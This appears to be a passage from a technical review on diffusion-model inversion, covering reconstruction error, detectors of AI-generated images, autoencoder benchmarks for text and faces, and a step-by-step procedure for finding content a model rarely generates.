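The two examples show that a bad reconstruction is an unreliable sign of rare content, because errors don't always grow where a model's images are sparse. With a single cluster, the value 1 is extremely improbable but stable, and only its noise of 10 indicates that it is rare. With two clusters, the value 0 has a density about 1,500 times lower than the value 1, but its noise of 0 is ordinary, so only the high coefficient indicates that it is rare.

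An analyst can combine both warnings by computing the density itself, which follows from a lemma in the paper's proofs:

log p(x) = log p_noise(z) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(x_t, t) dt.

The integral runs along the path from the image to its noise z. The divergence ∇·v is positive where neighbouring paths spread apart and negative where they come together. At the value 0, which lies between two clusters, the integral is −6.6, which lowers the density by a factor of about 745. Computing the exact divergence is too slow for large images, so analysts usually estimate it from random directions.

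Even an exact density would need careful reading, because it can favour plain images, as the likelihoods of GANs did.

Reconstruction error is cheaper to obtain, but several things besides probability affect it:

- **Step count.** With one cluster and ten steps, every value loses 62% of its size, whether it is common or rare. Errors are comparable only at the same number of steps with the same solver.

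- **Guidance.** Many samplers follow the velocity v_none + w × (v_prompt − v_none), where v_prompt takes the prompt into account, v_none ignores it, and w is the guidance strength. If an analyst inverts with w = 1 and regenerates with w = 5, the two runs follow different equations, and the mismatch remains with any number of steps. Using w = 5 both ways removes the mismatch, but the equation then no longer describes the distribution that the network learned.

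- **Prompt.** A caption that mentions a person changes the velocity at every step. The failed reconstructions shown in *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* used an empty prompt and 100 steps, so they say little about the same photographs with a good caption.

- **Plain areas.** *There and Back Again* (2024) compares known starting noise with the noise recovered by DDIM inversion, a common way of running a diffusion model backwards. The recovered noise was least accurate in plain parts of the image, where its values were too close to zero and varied too little. A clear sky could therefore make a photograph's noise look unusual even though the model draws skies all the time.

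Comparing photographs with generated images of similar scenes, under the same settings, controls for much of this.

### Real and generated images as models improve

Detectors of AI-generated images already make such a comparison. They reconstruct an image with a diffusion model and treat a small error as a sign that the image is artificial. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, argue that this works less well as models improve. They describe a reconstruction as

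R(x) = Π(x) + δ(x),

where Π(x) is the model's closest image to x and δ(x) is the error of the reconstruction process. For a generated image, Π(x) = x, which leaves an error of |δ(x)|. For a photograph, the error is |x − Π(x) − δ(x)|. As the model gets better, Π(x) approaches x, so δ(x) makes up most of the error for both kinds of image.

If every image can be generated from some noise, then Π(x) always equals x and the argument fails. It makes more sense to define Π(x) as the closest image to x that the model produces with ordinary probability.

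To remove δ, Qi and colleagues reconstruct x as x′, reconstruct x′ as x″, and compute |x − x′| − |x′ − x″|. If both reconstructions introduce about the same error, it cancels. For the value 1 in the one-cluster example, the errors nearly cancel with 100 steps (0.085 and 0.078) but not with 10 (0.62 and 0.24).

They then trained classifiers to tell real images from generated ones. DIRE, an existing detector, uses only the error of the first reconstruction, while their method also uses the difference. ADM, a diffusion model from 2021, made every reconstruction in 20 steps.

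| Classifier's training images | DIRE accuracy | Accuracy of both errors combined |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 ImageNet photographs, 40,000 images from ADM | 99.37% | 99.41% |
| 10,000 LAION photographs, 10,000 images from Kandinsky 3 | 92.96% | 94.55% |
| 10,000 LAION photographs, 10,000 images from SDXL | 94.83% | 96.42% |

These figures don't show that the gap shrinks as generators improve. The detectors in the lower two rows had less training data and a different mix of pictures. After training on Kandinsky 3 images, DIRE did worst on bedroom images from older diffusion models, with 73.5% accuracy for PNDM. It scored at least 99.4% on each of five newer text-to-image models, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap shrank as generators improved.

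The difference in file formats may also have helped the detector. In the main experiments, the photographs were JPEGs and the generated images were PNGs. When Qi and colleagues retrained their Kandinsky 3 detector using only PNGs, its average accuracy on the five newer models fell from 100% to 94.09%.

A direct test would have each of a series of increasingly good models reconstruct both photographs and its own images. If the argument is right, the gap in reconstruction quality between the two should shrink with each better model. An analyst looking for omissions should also measure this gap separately for each kind of object.

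### What the decoder cannot render

In a latent diffusion model, the sampling equation produces a compressed grid of numbers h, and a decoder D turns the grid into an image D(h). Ideally, the equation can produce any grid given the right starting noise, but D cannot produce most images from any grid. The containment argument that Bau and colleagues used for the later layers of a GAN also applies to the decoder. If D cannot render something, the model cannot produce it with any noise, prompt or guidance.

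*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders on their own, without any diffusion, using 6,000 images containing 76,126 pieces of text and 6,398 images containing 17,700 faces. They kept only text that a recognition program could read in the original image, then measured how often the program read exactly the same word after reconstruction. For faces, they used a face recognition network to compare the features of the original and reconstructed face, with a score of 1 meaning the features were identical. They also resized the images without compressing them to get an upper limit on the scores.

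| Autoencoder | Small text, 256 pixels | Small text, 512 pixels | Small text, 1,024 pixels | All text, 1,024 pixels | Small faces, 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 86.1% | 92.5% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 0.85 |
| SDXL | 6.9% | 16.5% | 31.4% | 67.8% | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 36.3% | 56.6% | 74.9% | 89.7% | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 50.7% | 70.3% | 83.7% | 93.1% | 0.52 |

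At 1,024 pixels, SDXL's autoencoder makes about two thirds of small words unreadable before the diffusion model runs. FLUX.1-dev's autoencoder makes far fewer unreadable. The columns don't all cover the same text, because smaller letters are included at higher resolutions.

The face score measures whether a face still looks like the same person. A distant figure at a church door could score 0.2 and still be recognisable as a person, so the result shows distortion rather than omission.

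Ordinary image scores can miss these losses. At 256 pixels, the UniTok autoencoder kept 44.6% of all words readable, and SDXL's kept 34.2%. SDXL's still scored better on pixel accuracy, because text takes up so little of most images.

*Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) and *KVAE* (2026) give newer results for scanned documents and similar images. A text score of 1 means every character matches, and misspelled words get partial credit. The middle column is calculated from the size of each compressed grid. An uncompressed colour image has 3 numbers per pixel.

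| Autoencoder | Numbers stored per pixel | Text score |
|---|---|---|
| KVAE-2D-2.0 | 0.50 | 0.976 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0, largest grid | 0.50 | 0.962 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.25 | 0.955 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.50 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.25 | 0.907 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0, strong compression | 0.19 | 0.856 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0, strongest compression | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Text survives better when the grid stores more numbers, but FLUX.2-dev's grid stores twice as many as FLUX.1-dev's and scores no higher. Training matters as well. *i1* (2026) finds that an autoencoder called VA-VAE visibly corrupts letters, and suggests the cause may be that its training photographs, from ImageNet, contain little text. When Wu and colleagues added 230,000 images with plenty of text to ImageNet, accuracy on small text rose only from 2.99% to 3.42%, whereas halving the downsampling along each side had raised it from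 0.02% to 2.99%.

Changing the training loss can have a much larger effect. *InsightTok* (Yue, Wei et al., 2026) trained an autoencoder with extra losses on cropped text and faces. This autoencoder kept 16.4% of small words readable at 512 pixels, while others with the same compression kept at most 2.3%. (These autoencoders store images as discrete symbols for generators that predict one symbol at a time, not for diffusion models.) Text and faces may therefore disappear partly because standard losses give small areas little weight, as a pixel loss does in GAN inversion.

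When a reconstruction fails, the encoder may have discarded the detail or the decoder may be unable to render it. To find out which, an analyst can start from the encoder's grid and search for the grid h that minimises ℓ(D(h), x). If the search makes a sign readable, the decoder can render it. But the diffusion model was trained on the encoder's grids, so its training data may not have included a readable example of such small lettering. If the sign stays unreadable after a well-tested search, the decoder probably can't render it.

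Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good generation either. *i1* compares text-to-image models built on different autoencoders. The model with Qwen-Image's autoencoder scored 0.266 on generating long passages of text, while the model with FLUX.2's scored 0.211, even though FLUX.2's autoencoder reconstructs document text more accurately.

### Scoring omissions object by object

As of October 2026, no published study appears to invert a diffusion model on photographs and score the omissions object by object. Related studies start from prompts instead. *Correcting Diffusion Generation through Resampling* (2023) counts an object as missing if the prompt mentions it but an object detector can't find it in the generated image. *Penalizing Boundary Activation for Object Completeness in Diffusion Models* (2025) tests Stable Diffusion 2.1 with prompts for 1,200 kinds of object and looks for objects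 that are cut off, such as a car without its rear half.

Prompt-based tests can only find omissions of things the prompt names. They would not reveal that a model asked for "a church in the evening" rarely puts people outside the church. The sparse-autoencoder study by Bohacek and colleagues could detect such a shortage, but it didn't invert the model.

### A procedure for an open latent diffusion model

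Full inversion needs a model's weights. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are suitable, since *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* ran both through Diffusers, a public software library. For tests of the autoencoder alone, *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) links to public copies of the FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image autoencoders. An analyst with enough computing power could also use the open recipe in *i1* to train a text-to-image model with one class deliberately left out, then check whether the procedure finds the gap.

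The steps below use people as the example.

1. **Choose the images.** Take a random sample of photographs, some with people and some without, at the resolution the model normally produces. Write a caption for each one that mentions everything important. As controls, generate images with people of similar size in similar scenes.

2. **Test the autoencoder.** Encode and decode each photograph, then mark the people as kept, shrunk, distorted, replaced or absent. Where they are damaged, search for a better grid. Keep the decoded images, because they are the fairest standard for the later steps.

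3. **Fix the settings.** Use the same caption, solver and number of steps in both directions, with a guidance strength of w = 1. (FLUX.1-dev takes the guidance strength as an input to the network, so there the analyst should keep one value throughout.)

4. **Invert and regenerate.** Repeat this with 50, 100 and 500 steps. If a person is missing at 50 steps but present at 500, numerical error caused the omission. With Euler's method, a 500-step inversion and regeneration runs the network 1,000 times, as much work as generating 20 images with 50 steps each.

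5. **Score the people.** Compare each result with the decoded image from step 2 instead of the original photograph. This avoids blaming the diffusion model for damage done by the autoencoder.

6. **Examine the noise.** Measure its overall length and how much it varies within the area that the person covers. Then change it slightly, regenerate, and compute the instability coefficient. Compare all three measurements with those for the control images. Unusual values only for photographs with people suggest that the model rarely produces such scenes.

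7. **Add noise and denoise.** Mix fresh random noise into the encoder's grids, h_t = (1 − t)h + tz, and run the sampler from t down to 0. Do this for the whole random sample at several values of t, and count the people each time.

8. **Ask for people directly.** Generate images from several prompts that mention people, with many different seeds. One clear success shows that the model can draw them.

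Step 7 probably gives the best evidence of a shortage, because it doesn't depend on whether some noise exists for each photograph. If the model is perfect and the photographs match its training data, the noisy grids have the same distribution as the sampler's own grids at time t. People should then appear in the same share of results at every t, although not always in the same pictures. At t = 1 nothing of the photograph remains, so the step simply counts how many generated images contain people.

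Suppose people appear in 100 of 1,000 photographs and in 98 of the decoded images. They also appear in 96 of the images denoised from t = 0.3, but in only 40 of those denoised from t = 0.8. The autoencoder can represent the people, and the model can complete them when their outlines are already present. The shortage arises at high noise levels, when the sampler determines the layout of the scene. If people also reappear in nearly every 500-step reconstruction, the model can produce them but rarely does so in ordinary sampling.
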